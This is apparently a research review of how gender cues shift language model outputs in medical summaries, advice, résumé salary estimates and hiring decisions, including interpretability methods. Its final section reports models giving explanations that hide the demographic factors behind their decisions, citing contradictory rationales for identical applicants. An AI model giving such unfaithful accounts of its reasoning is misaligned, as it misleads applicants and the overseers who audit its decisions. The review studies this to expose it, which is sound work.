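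Most of the gap must come from models leaving out women's diagnoses, not inventing men's. Rickman searched the output of all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented ones, 11 of them about women.

Gemma used a modest 4.7 per cent more physical health terms for men, or about one extra term in every five or six summaries. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the published significance level suggests, because the test treats every word as independent even though each version of a record supplied six summaries. If the six summaries repeated exactly the same terms, they should count as one, and the difference would no longer be significant. However, the test also ignores the pairing of the records, and accounting for it should make the comparison more precise. The difference in "text" is large enough to remain significant either way.

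Repetition matters even more for rare words. T5 used "gardening" 25 times in male summaries and never in female ones, but a handful of records, each summarised at six lengths, could account for all 25 uses.

Gemma's summaries were also more positive about women. On one measure, the share of positive sentences was 4.2 points higher for the female versions. This doesn't benefit women if the summaries are more positive because they mention fewer health problems. Sentiment is also a crude measure. The two tools Rickman used had a correlation of only 0.09, and he rejected a third because it gave different scores to gender-swapped copies of the same text.

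Adding people's actual gender, age and ethnicity did not improve the sentiment analysis. Gemma's summaries thus followed the stated gender, while the differences in Pan's thesis followed the original gender. These results are compatible because advice depends heavily on what is wrong with the patient, whereas a summary can present the same facts in many ways, so a title or pronoun can affect its wording more.

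Rickman argues that a care manager who reads such summaries may think the man has greater needs and act faster for him. He did not test this on care managers, who could also rely on visiting the person.

### Earlier conversation as a cue

A chatbot's input often includes the user's previous messages. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether those messages affect the answer to a later, unrelated question. They took 8,011 real conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats between language models and 1,396 people who gave their gender, age and ethnicity. To the end of each conversation they added a standard question, such as whether to see a doctor about a two-day headache. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered these questions, which covered medicine, law, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries.

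In some of these subjects, answers differed significantly between women and men, or between Black and white users, on more than half the questions. Both models were less likely to tell women they were eligible for benefits, and more likely to give them the answer that fits a liberal worldview. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women and gave them more legally favourable answers.

The effects were small. The largest average salary difference between any two groups was just over $400 a year. Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions on which each model's answers were least certain, where almost any change to the prompt can change the answer, so a smaller share of ordinary questions would probably be affected.

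Everyone ended with the same question, so differences in that question can't explain why women and men received different answers. They may have talked about different things beforehand, though, and the study controlled only for whether a conversation was unguided, about values or about a controversial subject, not for its particular topic. Some users may also have stated their gender outright. Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these cues, so despite the title, their results can't show that the way people talk was responsible. An earlier topic can even be relevant to the answer, as when a user has mentioned a chronic illness and the model may have good reason to recommend a doctor.

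The large share of affected questions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every question followed the same set of conversations. If women in PRISM happened to discuss one topic more often, and that topic made a model more cautious, this chance difference would affect many questions at once.

### Different cues, different conclusions

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller models on health, salary and legal advice. They preceded the same kinds of question with different cues, which were first names, explicit labels such as "User is a Black male", and earlier conversations. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave significant gender differences in opposite directions, so the choice of cue could change whether a model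 appeared to favour women or men.

A test with a single cue disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gender difference in 22.6 per cent of cases. Names never disagreed with the majority, but three of the six sets of gender cues were lists of names, so this doesn't show that names are the most reliable cue.

Tonneau and colleagues built 888,000 health prompts from each of two collections of conversations, but each set of prompts uses only 200 distinct conversations. There are 50 for each combination of race and gender, so a few unusual ones could produce an apparent gender difference. In one collection, the researchers were able to match conversations on their opening prompt, which limits differences in topic at the start but not as the conversation continues. They cite later work that found topic to be an important predictor of the advice a model gives after a conversation.

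*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to a user's gender, ethnicity or age on seven models. With eight tasks and three attributes, there were 24 comparisons for each cue. The groups received significantly different answers in 20 comparisons when the user stated the attribute in the prompt, in 9 when the cue came from real earlier conversations, and in only 1 when it was a name in the system prompt (the background instructions to the model).

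A plain statement had far more influence than indirect cues. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a user's statement about themselves as a request for a tailored answer. This matters for tests of bias, because people seldom announce their gender before asking about something else. Many of the gender differences involved non-binary users, so the count doesn't measure how often women and men received different answers. The study again had little control over the content of the real conversations, and it used only five for each group.

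### Writing style on its own

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) isolated style by rewording 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters without changing what was requested. They used GPT-4 to rewrite each request in two styles. The style associated with women used hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words ("we", "together"). The style associated with men was direct and used "I" and neutral adjectives.

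Across four models, requests written in the style associated with women tended to get simpler and less formal responses. The paper also describes these responses as shorter, but word counts differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails. The responses did not differ significantly in politeness, although the requests differed greatly.

Van Koevering and Field then combined each style with male and female names by adding "Sign off as", followed by a common name. The style had about the same effect as before, while the gender of the name had no significant effect on any measure of complexity. They call the name an explicit cue and the style an implicit one, whereas Tonneau and colleagues count names as implicit. The name is a weak comparison, however, because it appears only in an instruction about how to end the document. The experiment did not include a user who says "I'm a woman".

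Changing the style may also slightly change the request. In one of the paper's examples, "Compose an email" produces a finished email, while "Let's compose an email together" produces an offer to help, followed by a draft. The second response is more conversational partly because the user proposed working together. If the measures included that opening, the emails themselves may have differed less than the scores suggest. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 rewrites preserved the original task, but they compared each rewrite with its source, not the two styles with each other.

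Van Koevering and Field tested whether the models simply mirrored the user's style. The complexity of a request explained at most 34 per cent of the variation in the complexity of the response, and usually much less. This is evidence against simple mirroring, but a model could still respond to an invitation to collaborate without copying its vocabulary.

The rewrites also concentrate features that are uncommon in ordinary requests. Hedges appeared in about 5 per cent of the real prompts that the researchers examined, and tag questions in less than 1 per cent, so the effect on a typical woman's request is probably smaller than the experiment suggests. The size of the effect would depend on how differently women and men write to chatbots, which the study did not measure. The study's evidence on gendered language comes from earlier research in other settings, including an analysis of the dialogue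 in a Harley Quinn film. *StabilityBench* (2026) also uses assertive and hedging styles as gender cues, but treats them only as stylistic correlates, not true expressions of gender.

Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender, but their own results give little support to this. If a model simplified its response because it inferred that the user was a woman, a woman's name should also have made the response simpler, unless the model didn't use the name to infer the user's gender. A simpler explanation is that the model responded to the hedges and collective words themselves. Tonneau and colleagues found a similar pattern for race. One of their models never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet its answers changed more with that dialect than the other two models' answers did. Women could likewise receive different answers because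 of how they write, even from a model that never infers their gender.

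## Résumés: names, pronouns, gender fields and descriptive wording

In Van Koevering and Field's experiment, the wording of a request affected the response, but the gender of the name in it did not. Résumés allow a fuller version of that test because they contain both the applicant's name and a description of the applicant. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita and colleagues varied the two separately and had language models estimate each applicant's salary.

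### Twelve versions of each résumé

The researchers started with 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public collection covering 24 occupational categories. They made twelve versions of each, one female and one male for each of six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. A typical identity header was "Mrs. Nancy Wright (she/her)" or "Mr. Daniel Hill (he/him)". A clause about memberships and languages signalled race, but it was the same for women and men, so it can't explain a gender gap.

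The versions also contained three gender-coded descriptors, drawn from separate lists for women and men:

| Descriptor | Female versions | Male versions |
|---|---|---|
| Opening adjective | "caring", "gentle", "loyal" and seven others | "decisive", "analytical", "strong" and seven others |
| Leadership role | business leader, people manager, project director, team lead | business leader, senior manager, technical lead, board committee chair |
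| Colleagues' opinion (one of three) | "caring, supportive, pleasant, and empathetic" | "strategic, independent, and driven" |

Five models read every version: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and small models from the Llama and Mistral families. All are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Each model played both a "regular recruiter", who relied on intuition under time pressure and had no training in avoiding bias, and a "senior HR expert", who used standardised methods and had fairness training.

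The male version received a higher average salary than the female version in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98 to 2.82 per cent of the female average, or $756 to $2,715 a year. It also appeared in every racial group, but this adds little evidence because all six groups used the same descriptors. The senior role did not reliably reduce the gap. When the models considered the whole profile, only GPT-3.5's gap was significantly smaller for the senior role.

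### Crossing the header with the descriptors

To find out which cue was responsible, the researchers used the two-by-two design on the White and Black versions of 300 randomly chosen résumés, pairing each header with each set of descriptors. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so four models took part. The table shows how many dollars each change added to the estimated salary:

| Model and role | Male header | Male-coded descriptors | Both |
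|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, regular | −329 (n.s.) | 824 | 495 |
| Mistral, regular | 911 | 1,904 | 2,815 |
| DeepSeek, regular | 1,208 | 842 | 2,050 |
| Llama, regular | 1,171 | 2,059 | 3,230 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior | −152 (n.s.) | 1,182 | 1,030 |
| Mistral, senior | 368 (n.s.) | 2,245 | 2,613 |
| DeepSeek, senior | 403 (n.s.) | 1,337 | 1,739 |
| Llama, senior | 1,731 | 1,463 | 3,193 |

("n.s." means not significant after correction for multiple tests.)

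The male-coded descriptors raised the salary in all eight cases, and the male header raised it significantly in four, where it accounted for 32 to 59 per cent of the gap. But picking only the cases with a significant header effect favours those where the estimate happened to be high. Across all eight cases combined, the header accounts for 31 per cent of the total gap and the descriptors for 69 per cent.

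The individual shares are also imprecise. For Llama in the senior role, the 95 per cent interval for the header effect runs from $866 to $2,589. Even if we treat the total gap as exact, the header's share could be anywhere from 27 to 81 per cent.

The four non-significant results differ in how much they rule out. For GPT-4o-mini as a regular recruiter, the interval runs from −$690 to +$20, which practically rules out an advantage for the male header. For DeepSeek in the senior role, the published effect size implies an interval of roughly −$500 to +$1,300, so the header could matter as much there as it did in the regular role. Six of the eight estimates favour the male header, and both exceptions come from GPT-4o-mini.

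When Mistral acted as a regular recruiter, the header effect also depended on the wording. A male header added $457 to a résumé with female-coded descriptors and $1,365 to one with male-coded descriptors. By the same figures, male-coded wording added $2,358 for a man but only $1,450 for a woman. This could mean the model rewards assertive self-description less in women, but the interaction was not significant in any of the other seven cases.

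The parts of the header were changed together, but the title can matter on its own. When GPT-3.5 gave estimates in the role of a regular recruiter, the gap was $570 wider when the woman was called "Mrs." rather than "Ms.", so part of the apparent gender effect may be a response to marital status.

Keita and colleagues also told the models to estimate the salary "based on the name only". This widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. For GPT-4o-mini in the regular recruiter role, the gap roughly doubled, from $899 to $1,774. However, the models still received the whole résumé, including the descriptors, and the instruction may have encouraged them to use the name, so the result doesn't measure how much a name matters in ordinary use.

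### A gender cue or a qualification?

A "technical lead" and a "people manager" do different work, and a board committee chair would normally outrank a team lead. An employer who offers more for these roles may be paying for experience. If so, part of the descriptor effect is a response to a better résumé, and the claim that all versions had the same qualifications isn't quite true.

The crossed design provides some evidence on this because it measures the descriptor effect between résumés with the same header, which already contains a title and pronouns. In a separate check, four models given only the title and name identified the gender correctly in 99.9 per cent of answers. The descriptors therefore added almost no information about the applicant's gender, and must have affected the salary mainly through their meaning or through associations that apply to both sexes. Such an association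 could still have a gendered origin, for instance if a model learned from texts that mostly describe men that words like "decisive" go with high salaries.

Results for individual phrases also suggest that rank matters. Compared with "business leader", "senior manager" in the male version widened the gap in five of the ten combinations, by $448 to $1,525. "Technical lead" widened it in none, and with DeepSeek it narrowed the gap by more than $700 in both roles. But "board committee chair", which sounds at least as senior as "senior manager", had no significant effect.

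The researchers argue that the gap doesn't depend on which descriptors are used from each list, because that choice explains at most 0.3 per cent of the variance in the gap across pairs. That figure is less informative than it seems, because the estimates vary so much from one résumé to another. Even a phrase that appeared in half the pairs and produced the whole average gap would explain at most about 3 per cent of the variance, and less than 1 per cent for several models. The comparison also can't detect an effect shared by all the words on one list, which only the crossed experiment tests.

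A language model generated the lists, and no human readers checked them. We don't know whether recruiters would recognise "project director" as feminine, or whether they would consider the two lists equally senior. Ratings of both qualities would have let the researchers match the phrases on seniority and vary only how gendered they sound.

The template also began every summary with "A", which produced grammatical errors such as "A assertive" for four of the ten male adjectives and two of the ten female ones. If such errors lower salary estimates, they would have hurt the male versions more, so they can't explain the male advantage.

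A larger problem is that the descriptors' share of the gap depends on how different the researchers made the two lists. Every female version had female-coded wording and every male version had male-coded wording, whereas real applicants' wording overlaps. Suppose that 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men used the female-coded style. The average difference in wording would then be a fifth of that in the experiment, and the average descriptor effect would shrink from about $1,480 to about $300. The header effect would remain at about $660, because nearly every applicant gives a name. The header would then account for more than two thirds of the gap instead of less than one third. The experiment shows that both the header and the descriptors can affect a salary estimate, but how much each contributes among real applicants depends on how women and men write.

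### Job suggestions and recommendations

The same models also suggested ten jobs for each applicant and wrote a short recommendation. The suggested jobs often differed between the female and male versions, but that alone is weak evidence of a gender effect. In a test of GPT-4o-mini on eight résumés, the overlap between the top five jobs for women and men was 0.527, where 1 means identical lists. When the model answered the same prompt twice, the overlap was 0.517, so changing the gender made no detectable difference.

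The first job on the list was managerial slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. The male descriptors included "senior manager", so the models may simply have followed the résumé's wording.

The recommendations for women contained more words about warmth, and those for men more words about assertiveness. In the crossed experiment, these differences came almost entirely from the descriptors. The header had a significant effect in only one of 16 tests, where a male header led to fewer assertive words. When GPT-4o-mini acted as a regular recruiter, male-coded descriptors lowered the share of warm adjectives by 3.6 percentage points. After the researchers removed the adjectives that came from only one of the lists, the difference fell to 0.5 points and was no longer significant, because the model had mostly repeated words from the résumé.

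A model's recommendations are a poor guide to how it sets salaries. In the role of a regular recruiter, DeepSeek set salaries $1,208 higher for résumés with a man's header, but the header had no detectable effect on the warmth or assertiveness of its recommendations.

### Names and pronouns

Gerszberg and colleagues used 120 résumés from the same public collection to test gendered names, such as Emily, separately from pronouns after neutral names, such as Riley. Seven models, all dating from 2023 or early 2024, rated the applicant's qualifications, decided whether to hire them and set their pay.

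Most models assigned women lower pay than men, whether gender was indicated by names or pronouns. For two small models, LLaMA 7B and Mistral, the pay difference was about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names. Pronouns may be a stronger cue because they leave less doubt about gender, especially since the list of women's names included the unisex names Taylor and Alexis.

However, the two experiments differed in other ways. A model may associate the name Riley with a different age or background than the name Emily. The researchers measured the gap as the difference between the shares of women and men offered more than the average pay for the same résumé, and only the pronoun experiment's average included offers to "they/them" applicants. An experiment that combined every type of name with every pronoun, including "Emily (he/him)", could separate the two cues.

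Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two CVs for the same job, with pronouns after only one applicant's name. Models chose the applicant with pronouns 53 per cent of the time. The pronouns always matched the gender of the name, and listing them helped both women and men. The experiment therefore shows the effect of listing pronouns but doesn't compare "she/her" with "he/him".

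### The gender field

In some countries, including China, Japan and South Korea, a CV may state the applicant's gender in a separate field. Rozado measured how much such a field adds to the effect of a name. He had 22 models compare pairs of CVs for 700 job descriptions in 70 professions. Each pair appeared twice, with the female and male names swapped, so neither the quality of the CVs nor their order could favour one sex.

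The models chose the woman in 56.9 per cent of cases with names alone and in 58.9 per cent when the CVs also contained "Gender: Female" or "Gender: Male". The 2-point increase is the effect of repeating information that most of the names already gave. The field might have a much larger effect on a CV without a name. Rozado could have tested this by adding the field to CVs labelled "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", but he used those labels only to hide the applicants' gender.

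With neutral labels, the models chose "Candidate A" in 52.3 per cent of cases when all the men had that label and all the women were "Candidate B". This preference for A no longer affected the totals for men and women when Rozado alternated the labels. That result was to be expected, as with Young and Matthews' blinded vignettes, and isn't evidence that the models are fair when the text reveals gender.

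The order of the CVs mattered more than gender. Models chose the first applicant 63.5 per cent of the time. Given the overall preference for women, this means a woman listed first won about 70 per cent of comparisons and a man listed first about 57 per cent. A recruiter who always listed men first would see more men chosen, even though the models preferred women.

### Stated gender compared with names

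*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) compared stated demographics with names in 70 scenarios covering many kinds of yes-or-no decision, two of them about job offers. In one condition, the text described a person as, for example, "a 30-year-old white female". In the other, it gave the person's age and a name associated with a race and gender. Yang and colleagues later compared these scenarios with paraphrases.

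The model, Claude 2.0, was more likely to decide in favour of women than of men, and it also favoured non-binary people and people who weren't white. According to the paper's introduction, race and gender had smaller effects when the model had to infer them from names. But the detailed results report a larger effect of stated demographics "for race and non-binary gender", and don't mention women. The evidence that stating someone's race has a larger effect than implying it is therefore stronger than the evidence that the word "female" has a larger effect than a woman's name.

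The comparison hardly tests how strong the cues are for non-binary people, because few names suggest that someone is non-binary. Names also signal both race and gender, so a weak effect may mean that the model didn't recognise one of them.

### Why some studies favour women and others men

| Study | What differed | Output | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keita and colleagues | header and descriptors | salary | men |
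| Keita and colleagues | header only | salary | men in four of eight cases, no clear difference in the others |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | names or pronouns | hiring and rating | mostly women |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | names or pronouns | pay | men in most models |
| Rozado | names | choice between two CVs | women |
| Rozado | names | rating of one CV | women, by a negligible amount |
| Tamkin and colleagues | stated gender or names | yes-or-no decision | women |

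Differences between models can't explain the whole disagreement. DeepSeek-V3 was tested in both Rozado's study, where every model significantly favored women, and the main study by Keita and colleagues, where it estimated higher salaries for men. In the crossed experiment, DeepSeek in the regular recruiter role also estimated higher salaries for men when only the header changed, so the gendered wording wasn't the only reason for the reversal. The hosted versions of the model may not have been identical, but the more obvious difference between the studies is the task.

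Gerszberg and colleagues found that, across all their models, women were 14.5 per cent more likely than men to be hired with the same résumé, yet most models offered them lower pay. Averaged over all industries, the pay gap was less than 3 cents on the dollar, close to the 1 to 3 per cent that Keita and colleagues found. The hiring result was less consistent across models, and in the basic test with gendered names, the difference was significant for only two of six.

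This may be because the two questions draw on different things a model has learned. Real salary data contain a pay gap, and a model that predicts a typical salary may reproduce it. A question about whom to hire looks more like a test of discrimination, and training against bias may lead the model to favour women. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models overcompensate in this way, but none of these studies tested this explanation by comparing a model before and after such training.

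The size of the preference also depends on how the question is asked. When the models Rozado tested rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and the difference wasn't significant for any single model. Two similar CVs can receive the same rating, but when a model must choose between them, a slight preference may decide the outcome. Rozado deliberately used closely matched CVs, so the preference would probably change fewer decisions when one applicant was clearly better.

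*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, suggests that the direction of bias may also depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description. It cites JobFair, an earlier test with real résumés, which found a bias against men in résumé scores. That bias stayed largely the same when the researchers modified the résumés' content. This result concerns scores, so it doesn't conflict with the descriptor effect on salaries, but it does suggest that the role of wording varies with the output.

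Studies of real profiles can find an effect in another direction because women's and men's profiles differ in content. Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Team*, collected 1,000 profiles from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had three models choose software teams of six from groups of ten. The models were less likely to select people who listed "she/her", even after the researchers adjusted for features such as experience, education and the length of the biography. But the study did not swap the pronouns, so it can't rule out that the women described different skills that those measures missed. Running the same groups again with the pronouns reversed would show how much of the difference came from the pronouns.

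An overall preference for women can also hide a disadvantage for some men. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that five leading models, given applications with identical qualifications, favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. A test that changed only the gender of White applicants would have missed the disadvantage for Black men.

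## Evidence from inside the model and from its stated reasons

Changing the gender cues in a record or résumé can show that a cue affects a model's answer, but not how. A sex field, a pronoun, a name and a word such as "tearful" might all activate one internal representation of gender, or each might affect the answer through its own associations. If they share one representation, a developer could neutralise it to remove the effect of every cue, including indirect wording that word lists miss. Otherwise, an edit aimed at pronouns would not remove the effects of the other cues. Researchers have looked for evidence in models' internal activations and in the reasons models give for their answers.

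### Probes, patches and removed directions

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called an *activation*. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented model with two is enough to show the main techniques:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| She has chest pain | (3, 5) |
| He has chest pain | (1, 5) |
| She has a sore toe | (3, 1) |
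| He has a sore toe | (1, 1) |

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a weighted sum of these numbers. Here, a probe that predicts a woman whenever the first number is above 2 is always right. As with recovery tests, the probe's success doesn't mean that the model uses the information, since the model could calculate urgency from the second number alone.

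*Activation patching* tests whether the numbers affect the model's output. The researcher runs the model on "He has chest pain" and saves the activation (1, 5), then runs it on "She has chest pain" and replaces (3, 5) with the saved numbers before the remaining layers run. If the urgency score changes, something in the activation affects it. The choice of source text matters because a patch from "He has a sore toe" would change the complaint as well as the gender.

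To *remove a direction*, the researcher subtracts the average activation of the men's texts from that of the women's, which gives (2, 0), and scales it to length 1, which gives u = (1, 0). Each activation v then becomes

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is the value that every text should have along u. Setting b to 0 deletes the component, while setting it to 2, the midpoint between women and men, turns both chest-pain texts into (2, 5). The edit can also remove more than gender. If the word "anxious" raised the first number as well, the edit would erase some of the patient's anxiety.

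### Patient gender in clinical text

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used patching to find where a small open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, represents a patient's gender. They asked it to write short cases about patients with particular diseases. The model made 98 per cent of the sarcoidosis patients and 94 per cent of the multiple sclerosis patients women, compared with about 64 and 76 per cent of actual patients in the United States.

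The researchers then ran the model on "The patient is Male" and copied the activation for "Male" into the prompt that named the disease. The copy had the most effect at the last fragment of the disease's name in layer 18, a middle layer. At its original strength, the copied activation didn't reverse the patient's gender, but at double strength it made every patient a man. Doubling takes the activation outside its usual range, so the result shows that the model can respond to the signal but not how strongly it normally does.

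Ahsan and colleagues next took the activation from the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer. Once scaled up, it also made every patient a man. Outside medicine, it changed the gender in 25 of 26 test completions of sentences such as "The nurse was fired because". Activations from a direct statement of sex and from a clinical term that implies it can therefore shift this model's output in the same direction at the same layer. This is some evidence for a shared signal, but they didn't compare the two activations with each other or test whether removing one would cancel the other. Prostate cancer also establishes the patient's sex, unlike "tearful".

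A further experiment compared patching in a gender with writing it in the prompt. The researchers took 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by women with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with "patient", and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. When they patched in a gender, the model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men. When they wrote the gender in the prompt, the gap was 3.6 points. The match may be partly luck, since the patched figure averages four prompts and has a published margin of 2.2 points. For race, the patched gap was 8.25 points and the written gap was 4.3, so patching is not a reliable substitute for a written label.

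Ahsan and colleagues call the patched gender "implicit", which gives that word another meaning. Their patch comes from a plain statement of the patient's sex and contains no name, pronoun or indirect wording.

### Do different cues leave the same trace?

Van Koevering and Field came closer to comparing cues by probing the internal representations of a small Llama model. Their probes distinguished wording associated with women from wording associated with men with 98.8 per cent accuracy, but identified the gender of the sign-off name with only 71.7 per cent accuracy. Both probes were most accurate at the fifth layer. Van Koevering and Field conclude in their abstract that the two cues occupy the same representational space, but in their results section they describe largely separate parts of that space.

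The experiment doesn't settle which is right. A layer with 3,072 numbers per token has room for many unrelated signals, so two signals can peak at the same layer whether or not they coincide. The researchers could have tested this by applying the wording probe to the names or measuring the angle between the two directions. The difference in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because they averaged the activations over the whole prompt. This dilutes a name that appears once, while hedges and collective words can appear throughout. Oddly, the wording probe was also no better than chance on the initial token embeddings, even though one set of prompts contained far more words such as "maybe", which an average of the embeddings should already reflect.

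Van Koevering and Field also patched activations from one style into the other. The output changed a lot, especially when they patched the early layers. They didn't patch names, so their results don't show how the two cues compare, and they had no equivalent of the paraphrase baseline.

A better way to look for a shared signal is to train a probe on one kind of cue and test it on another. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, did this for 13 attributes of a user, including gender, on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For stated cues, they put a sentence such as "I don't have much money" before an unrelated task. For natural text, they added nothing and took the model's own best guess about the user as the correct answer. The table gives the range of macro F1 across the models, with chance at about 0.34:

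| Probe trained on | Tested on stated cues | Tested on natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Natural text | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

Holmov and colleagues conclude that stated cues can produce representations quite different from those that arise in conversation. If so, auditing a model by stating the user's gender may reveal little about how it behaves when it has to infer gender.

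However, the poor transfer may come from the training data. Each attribute value had only four stated phrasings, and the researchers tested the probes on new tasks but with the same phrasings. A probe could therefore score 0.99 by recognising those few sentences. The probes trained on natural text had no such shortcut and did much better than chance on stated cues, which suggests that the signals partly overlap. The results are also averages over attributes as different as income and trust in AI, with no separate figure for gender. More than half of the natural texts came from a collection of adversarial prompts, not ordinary chats.

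Other researchers have set cues against each other. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used probes and the models' answers and found that models inferred users' demographics, particularly gender and race, from stereotypical topics. For some groups, they did so even after the user had stated a different identity. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) found that, in Dutch, a male default could outweigh clearly female cues such as pronouns in a BERT model's internal representations. A sex field or a pronoun therefore doesn't always determine how the model represents gender. But these results don't prove that the cues share a signal, because a gender probe places every text on one scale regardless of how the model processes the text.

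### Editing gender out of a decision

Removing a direction is a stronger test because it can show whether a cue loses its effect on a decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried this on hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real résumés from IT workers, with names and pronouns that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

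With a simple prompt, the four open models' interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points. Adding a company's name, locations and culture description raised the gap to up to 11 points, in favour of Black applicants. The gender gaps followed a similar pattern and favoured women, but were generally smaller. The warnings therefore worked only with the simple prompt, much as the fairness instruction in triage prompts worked only for some models.

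Karvonen and Marks then calculated directions for race and gender from the invented scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues used, and moved every activation to the midpoint at every layer. This always cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. An edit derived from one kind of text therefore worked on another, although both kinds signalled identity through names.

They also tested implied identity, but only for race. They anonymised the résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and the same edit reduced that gap too, typically to below 2.5 points. This is the best evidence that a name and an indirect cue can act through a shared signal, because an edit for race should have little effect on other things a college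 suggests, such as prestige or region. They ran no matching test for gender, such as one using the name of a women's college, so the result doesn't show that an edit based on women's names would remove the effect of words like "caring" or "tearful".

The edit changed more than the gaps. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5 to 67 per cent. Correcting bias, which Karvonen and Marks give as the main cause of such changes, can't explain all of this rise. If the race and gender gaps had both been 11 points and simply added up, giving everyone the acceptance rate of the most favoured group would have raised the average by 11 points, but it rose by 13.5. The edit must have affected something else that the model used to judge applicants.

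Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested how indirect gender cues affect film recommendations. They generated matched conversations in which the user either dropped hints, such as hobbies or cultural references, or made neutral remarks. They measured how much the hints changed the models' activations and how much they shifted the recommendations towards gender stereotypes. For gender hints, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.16 to 0.69 across models, so larger internal changes accompanied more stereotyped recommendations in some models but not in others.

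Removing the gender direction had similarly uneven results. On Mistral, it reduced the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points when the conversation also contained hints about race, and by 4 points when it also contained hints about age. On Llama 3, it did not reduce the share at any strength. The researchers tried strengths of up to 5 and reported the one that worked best. A strength of 1 deletes the component along the direction, but a strength of 5 reverses it and makes it four times as large, so a strong edit may push the model the opposite way instead of making it ignore gender.

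Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a user's identity from that of the topic. If a user mentions football and the model recommends a football film, the model may have inferred that the user is a man or may have just stayed on the topic. They didn't use a probe to check whether the model still contained information about gender after the edit, so fewer stereotyped film recommendations don't prove that the edit removed it.

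None of these studies compares a sex field, a pronoun, a name and indirect wording inside one model on one decision. The Bordeaux model would suit this test because its weights can be inspected. Researchers could calculate a gender direction from records that state the patient's sex only in the field, remove it, and then swap the pronouns in the notes. If the pronouns no longer affected the urgency score, they probably acted through the same signal as the field; otherwise, they must affect the score in another way. Removing a random direction of the same size would show how much of the change came from general disruption.

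### What models leave out of their reasons

Hospitals and recruiters who use a commercial model usually can't inspect its activations, but they can ask it to explain its decisions. Karvonen and Marks checked whether such explanations revealed the biases they had measured. Using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, they found no explanation that mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the applicant's identity changed. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams on the stated grounds that her government experience was transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

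Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such unmentioned factors. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university applications. One language model read 30 sample applications and proposed factors that might affect the decision, with instructions for adding and removing each one. Another used these instructions to write two versions of each application. A third discarded factors for which the two versions also differed in other ways, which eliminated 42 per cent of the proposed factors.

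A factor counted as an unmentioned bias if it met two conditions:

- It changed decisions more often in one direction than in the other. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares the number of pairs accepted only in the first version with the number accepted only in the second. They corrected the threshold for the number of factors tested.
- The model cited the factor as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs whose decision changed. Repeating a detail such as "she" did not count, but dismissing gender as irrelevant did.

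"Unmentioned" therefore means rarely mentioned. The language model that checked the explanations agreed with human annotators 84 per cent of the time. When it erred, it tended to find mentions that were not there, which would cause some unmentioned biases to be missed rather than falsely reported.

Gender met both conditions in five models for hiring, five for loans and three for admissions. All of these effects favoured women, by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. This effect size is the same quantity as the pooled rate.

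The study doesn't show which gender cue mattered most. Some versions changed pronouns, some changed first names ("Neil" to "Neila"), and some added a sex word ("male Director"). The main results list these versions under nearly identical titles, such as "Gender" and "gender identity", that don't identify the cue. For Claude Sonnet 4, the four significant versions in hiring had effects of 2.8 to 5.1 points. Differences of that size could be chance even if the titles identified the cues, since the interval for the largest effect runs from 2.8 to 7.3.

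In the paper's university admissions example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected Christopher Taylor, calling his test score a "significant hurdle", but admitted Christina Taylor, saying her identical score might not fully reflect her ability. The paper attributes the difference to pronouns alone, although the first name changed too.
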